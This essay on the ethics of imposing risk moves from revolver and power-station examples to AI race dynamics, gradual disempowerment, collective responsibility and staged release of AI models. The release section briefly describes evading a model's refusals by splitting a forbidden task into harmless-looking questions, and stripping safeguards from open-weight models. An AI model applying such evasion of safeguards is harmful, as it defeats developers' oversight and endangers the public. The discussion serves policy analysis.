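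In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) survey several attempts to explain what the friend lost. Aaron James argues that people have a basic interest in controlling their own exposure to danger. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk on someone to laying death traps around her. Even if she never steps on one, she has fewer safe places to walk, and so less freedom to direct her own life.

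The trap example is persuasive when applied to someone who is awake and wants to go for a walk. But the sleeping friend wasn't about to choose anything, and his life went on as it would have if the gun had stayed in its drawer. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, concludes that a risk is harmful only through its effects, such as distress. On that view, the revolver wasn't bad for the friend, because he slept through it.

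People who live near the power station may sleep badly, and the philosopher Elizabeth Cripps observes that living with a risk can leave people unable to make plans even in unrelated parts of their lives. But distress doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because the owner could prevent it by keeping the fumes secret, and secrecy seems to make matters worse.

In March 2020, janitors complained that their contractors had sent them to clean Amazon offices without warning them that people with the coronavirus had used the offices. Amazon had taken great care to inform its technology and finance staff. A cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup said she wouldn't have gone to work if she had known. Not knowing spared her some worry but took away her chance to refuse. If she never caught the virus, it is easier to argue that someone treated her badly than that her life went worse.

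### A right not to be put at risk

We might say that the man with the revolver violated his friend's right not to be exposed to a risk of harm. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) explains why this right is hard to define. If it covered every risk, a woman would violate her neighbour's rights by making toast, because there is a tiny chance the toaster will start a fatal fire.

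Limiting the right to risks above some threshold, such as 1 in 500,000, doesn't seem to solve the problem. Suppose the man first picks his gun at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. The chance of killing his friend is now 1 in 600,000, below the threshold. It still seems outrageous for him to pull the trigger for fun, and anyone nearby could rightly use force to stop him.

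Thresholds also give strange results when many people share a risk. In an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, a landowner can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond he shares with one neighbour or in a river with a million people downstream. The neighbour would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, while each person downstream would have a one-in-a-million chance. The threshold rules out the pond and allows the river, even though, if the risks are independent, the chance that somebody downstream is harmed is nearly two in three. A power station's fumes are much more like the river case, because they expose many people to a small risk each.

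McCarthy himself holds that people have a right against *every* risk, but good enough reasons can override it. If I suddenly need a drug to stay alive and you have plenty, I may take some without asking, even though it is yours. Similarly, the woman infringes her neighbour's right when she makes toast, but she is allowed to. Smith finds this hard to believe, because a right that a wish for toast can override protects people very little.

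McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is acceptable when firing the revolver isn't, and he points out that the man with the revolver *intends* to create the risk. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers him toast if he will fire a revolver, again chosen from a large set of mostly empty ones, at his sleeping friend. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but he is hardly any better than a man who does it for the thrill.

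Smith proposes that we consider whether a harm would be *normal* as well as how probable it is. A toaster fire is abnormal because something, perhaps the wiring, has to go wrong first. When a revolver's cylinder stops at the loaded chamber, nothing has gone wrong with the gun. This helps distinguish a power station that poisons people while working properly from one that would do so only if several valves failed. But normalcy can't be all that matters, because if the valves were likely to fail within ten years, the residents would have a strong complaint even though each failure was a malfunction.

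### Being in someone else's power

In 2018 Google was testing self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, and some residents slashed the cars' tyres and threw rocks at them. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. The boy's father said he didn't want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his wife complained that nobody had asked the family about joining a "beta test".

Maheshwari and Nyholm think residents like these suffered a form of *domination*. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere with the other's choices at will and with impunity. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The man still isn't free, because the master could change his mind. In Arizona, companies had moved their tests from states with stricter rules, such as California, and no law required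 them to consult the people who used the streets.

This explains what is wrong with the revolver even when the chamber is empty. It also explains why some risks that other people control don't bother us. A swimming coach exposes pupils to danger, for example, but the pupils can find another coach. The degree of domination depends on how easily people can leave and how well courts and regulators restrain the powerful.

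Domination depends on power more than on danger. Whoever runs an unregulated power station could dominate the whole town even if the station never hurt anyone. If the station were closely regulated, they might dominate nobody, even if it killed ten people a year. The complaint about this power over people therefore adds to the complaint about deaths and can't replace it.

Maheshwari and Nyholm also suggest that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. This seems too strong. If a company that answered to nobody ran a flood barrier protecting a million people, the residents should demand a regulator and a right to sue, but they would be foolish to demand the barrier's removal. The remedy for domination is usually to control the power, which doesn't require every resident to agree to every risk.

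### Complaints before and after the harm

Theories based on complaints, such as Scanlon's, give a simple account of the scooters and the power station. A rider who dies loses as much as a resident who dies, but the rider, unlike the resident, could have avoided the risk by walking, which weakens any complaint against the manufacturer.

These theories become harder to apply once we ask when to compare the complaints. We could compare them beforehand (the *ex ante* view), when everyone faces only a chance of harm, or afterwards (the *ex post* view), when we know who got hurt.

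Suppose a city of one million people is deciding whether to add a new disinfectant to its water for a year. The disinfectant would spare everyone one day of stomach illness, but it would kill one resident who has a rare condition that doctors can't detect. If the average resident has 40 years left, or about 14,600 days, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of about 21 minutes of life.

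| When we compare | Largest complaint if the city adds it | Largest complaint if it doesn't | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A risk that costs 21 minutes of life on average | One day of illness | Add it |
| After | A death that costs 40 years of life | One day of illness | Don't add it |

Almost anybody would choose the disinfectant beforehand. Afterwards, one person has lost 40 years so that others could each avoid a day of illness. On Scanlon's view, the others can't combine their small complaints to outweigh that person's large one.

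The *before* test seems more sensible here, but its answer depends on what the city knows. Suppose a new blood test reveals that the person with the condition is Maria. The disinfectant would be certain to kill her, so even the *before* test now forbids it, although the number of deaths is the same and only the city's information has changed. A city that wanted to go ahead would have a reason not to run the blood test. We could add a rule that the city must look for people at special risk, which makes sense if it could then bring Maria bottled water. But if there was no way to protect her, it would still be strange for her life to count for so much more once the city had identified her.

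When everyone faces the same risk and gets the same benefit, the *before* test gives the same verdict as adding up all the gains and losses, the method Scanlon wanted to avoid.

The *after* test avoids both problems but forbids far too much. If a city builds enough bridges, a worker will eventually die on one of them, and no commuter will save enough time to match that loss. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Risks and impositions*, Scanlon considers a principle that would allow such risky projects if those in charge take a certain level of care. Someone who is badly injured despite the precautions has an obvious reason to reject it, but the people who would benefit may have good reason to object to anything stricter. This compromise is plausible, but we still have to decide how much care is enough.

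### Could everyone have a veto?

Requiring consent from everyone a project puts at risk, on the grounds that imposing a risk wrongs them, would give each of them a veto. A large project affects thousands or millions of people, and some of them will always refuse, so nobody could build a railway, run a hospital incinerator or even open a new road. The people who would have benefited could also complain, because a single neighbour who refused would be controlling their lives.

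The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes this objection seriously but still focuses on individuals. In his 2003 article "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance", he argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but he allows exceptions when exposing a person to a risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but in return they can all get around.

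This standard is stricter than asking whether the total benefits exceed the total harms. If the power station's electricity all goes to a distant city, the people who breathe the fumes can object, however useful the electricity is. To meet the standard, the owner would have to lower these people's bills or pay for a clinic, or they would have to benefit from similar risks that fall on the city. But the standard doesn't require anyone's consent, so it can allow a person to be exposed to a risk she has explicitly refused. Hansson acknowledges this. Häggström (2025) reports in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that Hansson thinks it is wrong to call an arrangement "informed consent" if individuals can't opt out.

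Somebody still has to decide whether the system is fair and works to everyone's advantage. The owner of the power station is a poor choice to judge this, and so is the developer of an AI system.

### Häggström's case for democratic consent

Häggström begins with a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge starts to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, but the driver does give them the choice. Häggström objects that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was about to decide whether to release GPT-5 after asking few or none of the eight billion people whose lives it might put at risk.

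He finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, and the test went ahead. A 1946 report by three physicists still called further work on the question "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so nobody was in danger from it, but the people who decided to go ahead didn't know that.

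OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. This doesn't refute him, just as an empty chamber doesn't excuse the man with the revolver. But we also can't assume that releasing GPT-5 carried a serious risk, as firing the revolver did. Häggström says he wouldn't object to a one in a million trillion trillion chance of disaster, since he takes bigger risks whenever he crosses the street. His argument therefore depends on how dangerous AI development is. He puts the current risk of extinction in double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that it is small.

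Häggström accepts that individual informed consent doesn't fit here. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) explain in *Can AI be Consentful?* that consent in medicine is valid only if the patient is capable of deciding, has adequate information and chooses freely. Nobody could obtain that from eight billion people, and one refusal would stop everything. But Häggström thinks companies still need the population's collective consent, given democratically. He adds that they would need it even if there were no risk of extinction, because their plans, if successful, would transform jobs and the rest of society.

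In practice, he wants elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's people before anyone builds superintelligence.

A vote doesn't give individuals the control that a patient has. Someone who votes no and loses faces the same danger as before, so a vote won't satisfy a person who believes in a strong right against risk. It better answers the complaint about domination, because the decision no longer depends on one company's will and the losing voter had as much say as anybody else. But a majority can mistreat people, as the customers could by outvoting the drivers over the self-driving vans. Hansson's requirement that a risk should work to each person's advantage could therefore limit what a majority may approve.

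### Deaths from saying no

Bostrom would answer that refusing a technology can also harm people who have no control over the decision. If a majority votes against superintelligence, the retired nurse will die of old age without having agreed to that decision. The same problem arises with self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that allowing these cars on the roads when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

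These deaths count, and someone who demands consent for action but not for delay needs to explain why. One explanation is that killing people differs from failing to save them. The voters didn't cause the nurse's illness, whereas a developer whose launch failed would have harmed everyone. Some philosophers reject this distinction, but even they should hesitate to leave the decision to a company. If billions of lives are at stake either way, everyone has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to ask them all.

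The reply is a stronger objection to requiring a *solid* majority. If approval requires 60 percent and only 55 percent are in favour, the other 45 percent can make everyone wait. Häggström could respond that a society can reverse a no next year but may never be able to reverse a yes. This is a good reason for caution about superintelligence, but a weaker one for self-driving cars, which a government can take off the road. People who die before the next vote also won't benefit if a no is later reversed.

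### Voters who don't understand what they are voting on

People misjudge technological risks, as the typical American driver misjudges their own safety. Giving people the facts may not change their minds, since participants in one study who learned about this bias still wanted self-driving cars to meet the same level of safety. A vote on AI might therefore reflect people's distrust of machines more than any estimate of what the machines will do.

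But the study doesn't show that this distrust was irrational. Someone might reasonably want more evidence about a new kind of driver than about a familiar one, even when asked in a questionnaire to assume that both are equally safe. The people who know most about AI systems include those who stand to make the most money from them, so letting only experts decide would introduce a different bias. Häggström's condition that voters be well informed is also hard to apply, because somebody has to judge when they know enough, and a developer who disliked the likely result could always say that the public wasn't ready.

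People who vote for "AI" this year also can't know what companies will build in three years. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a similar problem with consent to the use of personal data. A voice actor agrees to record audiobooks, but the resulting system could later imitate her giving financial advice or endorsing a politician, which she never considered when she agreed. Voters could vote again as the technology changes, or approve it only under certain conditions, but this helps only if someone can still stop a system that breaks those conditions.

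### People who don't get a vote

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. If a bare majority of Americans approved a system that might kill people anywhere in the world, roughly 2 percent of the people at risk would have agreed to it. An American election could stop American companies from dominating Americans, but it would give someone in Nairobi no more control than before.

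Häggström proposes starting with regulation in the United States, where the leading companies are, and moving soon afterwards to binding international agreements. This order is practical, but it falls well short of a decision by a worldwide majority. People in most countries feel more positive about AI than Americans do, so they might not vote to slow down. They might lose medicines they wanted under an American ban, or face a danger they didn't want after an American launch. A treaty would give their governments a say, although many of those governments don't hold free elections.

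## Who is responsible when no one controls how a technology develops?

A treaty would give governments some say over AI, but many of the people building it say they don't control its pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. They said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". If they are right, a dangerous technology could arrive even though most of the people building it wanted to go slower, and it would be hard to say who was to blame.

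### Two developers in a race

Suppose two companies are developing similar AI systems, and each can be careful or fast. The table shows what they earn.

| | Second company careful | Second company fast |
|---|---|---|
| First company careful | 3 each | First earns 1, second earns 4 |
| First company fast | First earns 4, second earns 1 | 2 each, and outsiders lose 10 |

The first company earns more by going fast, whatever the second does. If the second is careful, going fast earns the first 4 instead of 3. If the second is fast, going fast earns it 2 instead of 1. The same is true for the second company, so both go fast and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies understand the situation, and neither wants to hurt outsiders. The same was true of Morrow's skippers, decent people who overfished their bay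 once they had winches.

A fine for going fast changes the result if it is larger than 1. With a fine of 1.5, going fast earns 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, so being careful is better in both cases. Both companies would then be careful, so neither would pay the fine and both would earn more than before. They might even lobby for it.

Companies that compete year after year can also restrain each other. Suppose each promises to be careful until the other goes fast, and then to go fast forever. If a company that breaks the promise gains 1 unit this year and loses 1 in every later year, it gains nothing overall by cheating as long as the race has at least a 50 percent chance of continuing each year. If the rival takes an extra year to notice, that chance has to be at least 71 percent. The promise is worthless if both companies know which year is the last. This is a particular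 problem with superintelligence, because a company may think that whoever builds it first will win for good.

The companies may also fear for themselves. Suppose that if either company goes fast, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' earnings. Going fast against a careful rival then earns 2.8 on average, less than the 3 each company earns when both are careful, so companies that trust each other will both be careful. But against a fast rival, going fast still earns more than being careful, 1.4 instead of 0.7, so they will race if they distrust each other.

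Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a more realistic model. Two firms choose how quickly to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is easier to sustain when the firms are patient and safety research is faster. It is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

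This is encouraging, but the firms in the model hold back only because a disaster would ruin them too. Harm that falls entirely on outsiders, like the loss of 10 in the table, would give them no reason to slow down.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such a race. They paired 338 participants, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, and their general risk attitudes didn't predict their choices. They were much more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to make them less careful,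 though this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

The game tempted people more than the race in the table does. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same payoffs, two unsafe players earned 2 each per round, while two safe players earned only 1 each. The setbacks also hit only the player who took the risk, so we can't tell whether people would race as readily if strangers could be harmed.

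Some developers seem to feel the same pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than its predecessors, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

### Technology beyond anyone's direction

Some writers think that whole societies develop technology in this way. The French thinker Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that modern technology follows its own rules and that neither politics nor morality steers it. He thought that people adopt whatever is most efficient, and that efficiency gradually replaces human well-being as the goal. Son's encyclopedia article *Autonomous Technology* explains that Ellul was writing about the whole system of machines and methods, not any one invention.

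Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, defends a milder version, partly by retelling Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. Herders soon bought their own because snowmobiles let them do the annual roundup in a single operation. They stopped spending the winter near their animals, so tame reindeer went wild, and then only an organised group of snowmobiles could round them up. The reindeer had fewer calves, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families couldn't afford the machines, sold their animals and gave up herding, and a highly equal society quickly became unequal.

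The herders chose to buy snowmobiles, but nobody chose the rest. Winner calls this "technological drift".

One objection to calling technology out of control is that it hides the choices people make. One of Winner's own stories illustrates this. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and ordered his army to stop its advance in the west. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him this was impossible because planning the troop movements had taken a year. But Winner acknowledges that the historian Barbara Tuchman pointed to evidence that the army could have stopped. If so, the Kaiser still had a choice, and gave it up because an expert told him he had none.

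Historians of technology make a similar point about bicycles. In the nineteenth century, a design with a huge front wheel competed with the modern one. They argue that the modern design won because people came to see cycling as transport instead of sport, not because it was inevitably more efficient. Ellul's defenders reply that he never claimed each invention follows a fixed path, only that nobody controls the system as a whole. This is fair, but it leaves much room for choice, because people who can change one technology after another can change much of the system. Winner himself thinks technology is only partly autonomous, and that people let it get out of control by ignoring its political side.

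In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies the objection to AI, arguing that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. The race in the table supports this, since a modest fine would stop it. But someone has to recognize the need for a fine in time to introduce one.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In 1908, for example, it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog. Once the smog was obvious, whole cities depended on driving.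 *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then many people have an interest in keeping the technology and will resist controls.

AI seems to fit this pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and now wants to slow down. But about 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so slowing down has become much more expensive.

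*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge described a tendency rather than a true dilemma. People often know something about a technology's effects while they can still change it. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. The Skolt Sámi might have kept some of their herds tame for a few winters while they tried out snowmobiles on the others. They could have done this without a forecast, knowing only that new machines often have unexpected effects. So a developer who couldn't have foreseen a particular harm may still be at fault for leaving no way to undo the change.

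### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could take this kind of drift much further. In their account, people could lose control without any AI system planning it, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks. Most stories about losing control of AI instead involve a system that suddenly seizes power.

According to this argument, economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Companies need workers, who have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, as well as police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, every government could fund itself by taxing AI companies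 and enforce its orders with machines.

Competition would push everyone to hand decisions to AI. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would be slower than one that didn't, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the change could begin while people still have their jobs, if workers who defer to AI assistants outcompete those who work alone. Eventually, people might have no influence over the economy or the state, and might be unable to afford the land and energy they need to live.

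The main reply is that people would notice and stop it. They could still vote to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would only move the problem, because people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Companies made rich by AI could also spend their money on influencing voters and politicians.

Their answer shows that the remedy is risky, but not that it would fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, and slow change gives people more time to interrupt it. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from ordinary taxpayers. But Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, and a country run by AI might not. Noticing a problem also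 isn't enough to solve it, since the skippers in the bay could all see the fish disappearing and still needed a quota.

### Do we answer only for what we control?

Many people believe that we are responsible only for what we control. Suppose two equally drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement, and one of them hits a child. By this principle they deserve the same blame, because neither controlled whether a child was there. Thomas Nagel pointed out that we don't usually judge people this way, and that if we applied the principle strictly, we could blame people for very little, because their characters and circumstances also depend largely on luck.

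Even if we accept the principle, it excuses less than it seems to. A company that can't control whether there is a race can still choose how fast to go. How good its excuse is depends on whether it could prevent the harm by slowing down alone. In the table, outsiders lose 10 only if both companies go fast, so either company could have protected them by giving up 1. If one fast company were enough to do the damage, a company that slowed down alone would lose 1 and protect nobody, so it could more reasonably claim it had no choice.

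People can also be to blame for losing control. Winner points out that in Mary Shelley's novel, unlike most of the films, Frankenstein's creature is harmless at first. Victor Frankenstein panics when it comes to life, runs away and leaves it to look after itself. When they meet again more than two years later, it is strong, angry and beyond his control. He can be blamed for abandoning it, though not for failing to restrain it later.

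The same reasoning applies to programs that surprise their makers. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a programmer who doesn't fully understand what a program will do isn't fully responsible for the result. Winner asks what would then prevent such a program from doing serious damage. The programmer still chose to run a program that nobody could predict, even if they didn't choose what it did.

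### The problem of many hands

Often so many people contribute to a bad result that none of them seems responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Winner gives the example of Lieutenant William Calley, who stood trial for the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. His lawyers argued that he was a tiny part of a vast army, while his superiors, who were far from the killing, said that they couldn't control everything that happened in the field.

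Part of the puzzle comes from assuming that each person is less to blame when more people are involved. If two men push a car over a cliff with someone inside, each is to blame for the death, and a third man's help doesn't make the first two less guilty.

But unlike those men, people in large organisations often don't know what they are doing. Suppose an engineer finds a way to train a model faster. A tester shortens her checks because a colleague has told her that the new model is much like the old one, and a manager approves it after reading a one-page summary. If the model then causes a disaster, we may find only a few small mistakes, none of them nearly as bad as the result. In that case we can blame the company for not making sure that somebody had an overall view of the work. Leaders may instead arrange not to hear bad news, as Winner warns, so that they can later say truthfully that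 they didn't know, but their ignorance is then a reason to blame them more.

### Does one contribution matter?

A person can also say that the result would have been the same without them. Gunnemyr (2021) calls this the inefficacy argument in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*. It is a particular problem for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that they can condemn an act only if it makes a difference. They therefore seem unable to condemn any of the acts that together do great harm.

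Kagan's solution is to look at each person's chance of making a difference. Suppose an AI company installs another gas turbine for every 10,000 new subscribers, and the fumes from each turbine shorten the neighbours' lives by a total of 20,000 days. A new subscriber has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the next order. Subscribing therefore shortens the neighbours' lives by a total of two days on average, even though most subscribers make no difference.

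*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) rejects this solution. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses one difficulty, which is that the system may have slack. If the company has plenty of spare power, a subscriber who knows this can be confident that the company isn't close to ordering more. The average is a reasonable guide only for people who don't know where the next threshold is.

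The philosopher Julia Nefsky (2016) makes a more basic objection in *Featured Philosop-her*, that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference. *What Is the Point of Helping?* discusses Parfit's example of many people who can each add a pint of water to a tank, which is then shared equally among thousands of wounded men. Together the donors can end the men's thirst, but no man could tell whether the tank had received one more pint. Kagan argues that some pint must make a noticeable difference, since otherwise all of them together would make none. Nefsky replies that this doesn't follow, because removing a single grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, even though removing all the grains does.

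She concludes that we can help bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. If too few people might give water, then a pint isn't superfluous, even if nobody would notice its absence. Walsh accepts that a person can help in this way but denies that this is enough to create an obligation, and places the responsibility on the group as a whole. This view is hard to apply when the group is every user of a chatbot, because they can't meet or make decisions together.

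The dispute matters more for users than for developers. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, and each affects how fast the others go.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Developers have a different reason to think their choices don't matter: a rival would do the same thing. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic argued against pausing alone because this would only change who leads the field.

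Sometimes it is true that someone else would have built a technology anyway. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so we would almost certainly have had telephones without Bell. The argument is much weaker if the rival would take longer. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk from AI. If he is right, a company whose rivals are two years behind can't dismiss its own effect by saying that they will eventually build the same technology.

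The claim that others will go ahead regardless can be true of each company but false of all of them together. If only five labs can build a system, each may be right that the other four will go ahead, but if all five stopped, nobody would build it. What rivals will do also depends on what they expect from each other. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger thezvi, criticised Amodei for saying in a January 2026 essay that others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

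Supporting a slowdown in AI research is easier than carrying one out, and past cases give reasons for both hope and doubt. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference did much to keep early genetic engineering from advancing faster than their understanding of its risks. It also notes that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

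Suppose a company is right that if it refuses to build a system, a rival will build the same one on the same day with the same care. On a consequence-based view, the harms are then no reason to refuse and the benefits are no reason to build, because the rival's system would cause the same harms and cure the same diseases. The company can't use this argument to dismiss the harms and still count the cures in its favor. It can appeal only to what its choice would change, such as its own profits.

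Many developers say they would be more careful than whoever would build the technology in their place. Suppose a company's system would do 100 units of harm on balance, a careless rival's would do 120, and there is room for only one of them. If *p* is the chance that the rival steps in when the company refuses, refusing leads to 120 × *p* units of harm on average. Building the system does less harm only if *p* is above 83 percent, so it isn't enough that the rival will probably step in. But there is usually room for both, so the careful company doesn't replace the careless one and may make it hurry. Developers make a related comparison, called marginal risk, when they decide whether to release a system. A group in which each member decides alone faces a further problem called the unilateralist's curse.

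### The chemist who could refuse

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which someone else will certainly do the work if one person refuses it. George is a chemist with small children who is struggling to find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

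Taking the job looks clearly right if we judge it by its consequences, because George's family would have an income and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt this, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than what others do. George's reason for refusing, that *he* should not make weapons, is agent-relative. It is still a reason when somebody else will make them. If his aim were instead to minimize weapons research in the world, he should take the job.

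Critics find George's refusal self-indulgent, because he avoids taking part in the harm while others may suffer for it. The criticism is stronger when more is at stake, as Williams recognised. In his other case, a captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners and offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it, but that this was less obvious than utilitarians make it seem. So an agent-relative reason can make it wrong for someone to take part in a harmful project, but the consequences of refusing can be bad enough to outweigh that reason.

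Some people in the AI industry have refused to keep taking part. Sharma reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Another employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before and complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Anthropic can presumably replace them, but resigning in public may persuade others to act, which George's quiet refusal would not. A colleague who stays to work on safety can say that her own work isn't the harmful part, whereas George would have done the weapons research himself. It is harder to say whether her work makes the project safer or only makes it easier for the company to continue.

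People who agree on all these facts may still divide the blame differently. In the race between the two companies, a consequentialist would ask what difference each company made. A follower of Nefsky might blame an engineer who helped without making any difference, and a follower of Williams would ask what each person did personally. The race is bad for the outsiders whichever view is right, and a legislature could impose the fine that stops it without first deciding who deserves the most blame.

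## How should a developer judge whether to release an AI system?

A company that has built a powerful AI system has to decide who else may use it. Any step that gives outsiders access counts as release, and each step gives up some control. Suppose a company trains a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The model could help a bank repair its systems or a thief break into them.

### Handing over control in steps

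At first, only employees use the model. The company can log everything they do and switch the model off at any time. Outsiders still face some risk, because someone could steal the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, but they warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

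The company might next give access to a few partners, such as banks and browser makers. It knows who they are and can end any partner's access. The new risk falls mostly on customers of firms without access, because a dishonest employee at a partner could use the model against them.

Publishing a security fix can endanger the people it is meant to protect. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws being fixed and built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page.

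In a supervised service, anybody with an account can send requests to the model, which runs on computers the company controls. The company can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did this when it found people using its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. But an attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, and the company can't take back an answer it has given. Some services also let customers train the model further on their own examples, which can weaken its safeguards.

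Finally, the company can publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model. The developer can no longer see who uses it or make anyone install a correction. Websites can delete the copies they host, but not the copies on people's own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a thief doesn't need the skill to remove the safeguards, because a skilled team can remove them once and post the result. Everyone who relies on unrepaired software is then at risk, wherever they live.

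Researchers described most of these steps between 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, and 2023. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged six levels of access from fully closed to fully open and described a tension between concentrating power and reducing risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that this early work left the decision to developers, and proposes that regulators decide who gets which level of access.

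Newer frameworks give more guidance on choosing a step. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: a developer may publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. They judge a model by the worst that a well-equipped team could make it do after removing its safeguards, which is a stricter test than observing its behaviour on release day. The zone also depends on how well society can defend itself, so a model could move from yellow to green as people repair their software. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, makes GLM-5.3 and has an interest in keeping open releases possible, but this test is not lenient.

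Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) advises developers to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" and to reconsider as defences improve. This favours starting with a restricted release when the evidence is poor, since a developer can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are public.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Thieves already have tools for finding software flaws, so the company shouldn't blame every future break-in on its model. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement, as of January 2025, that looking at marginal risk is the right way to assess the risks of openness.

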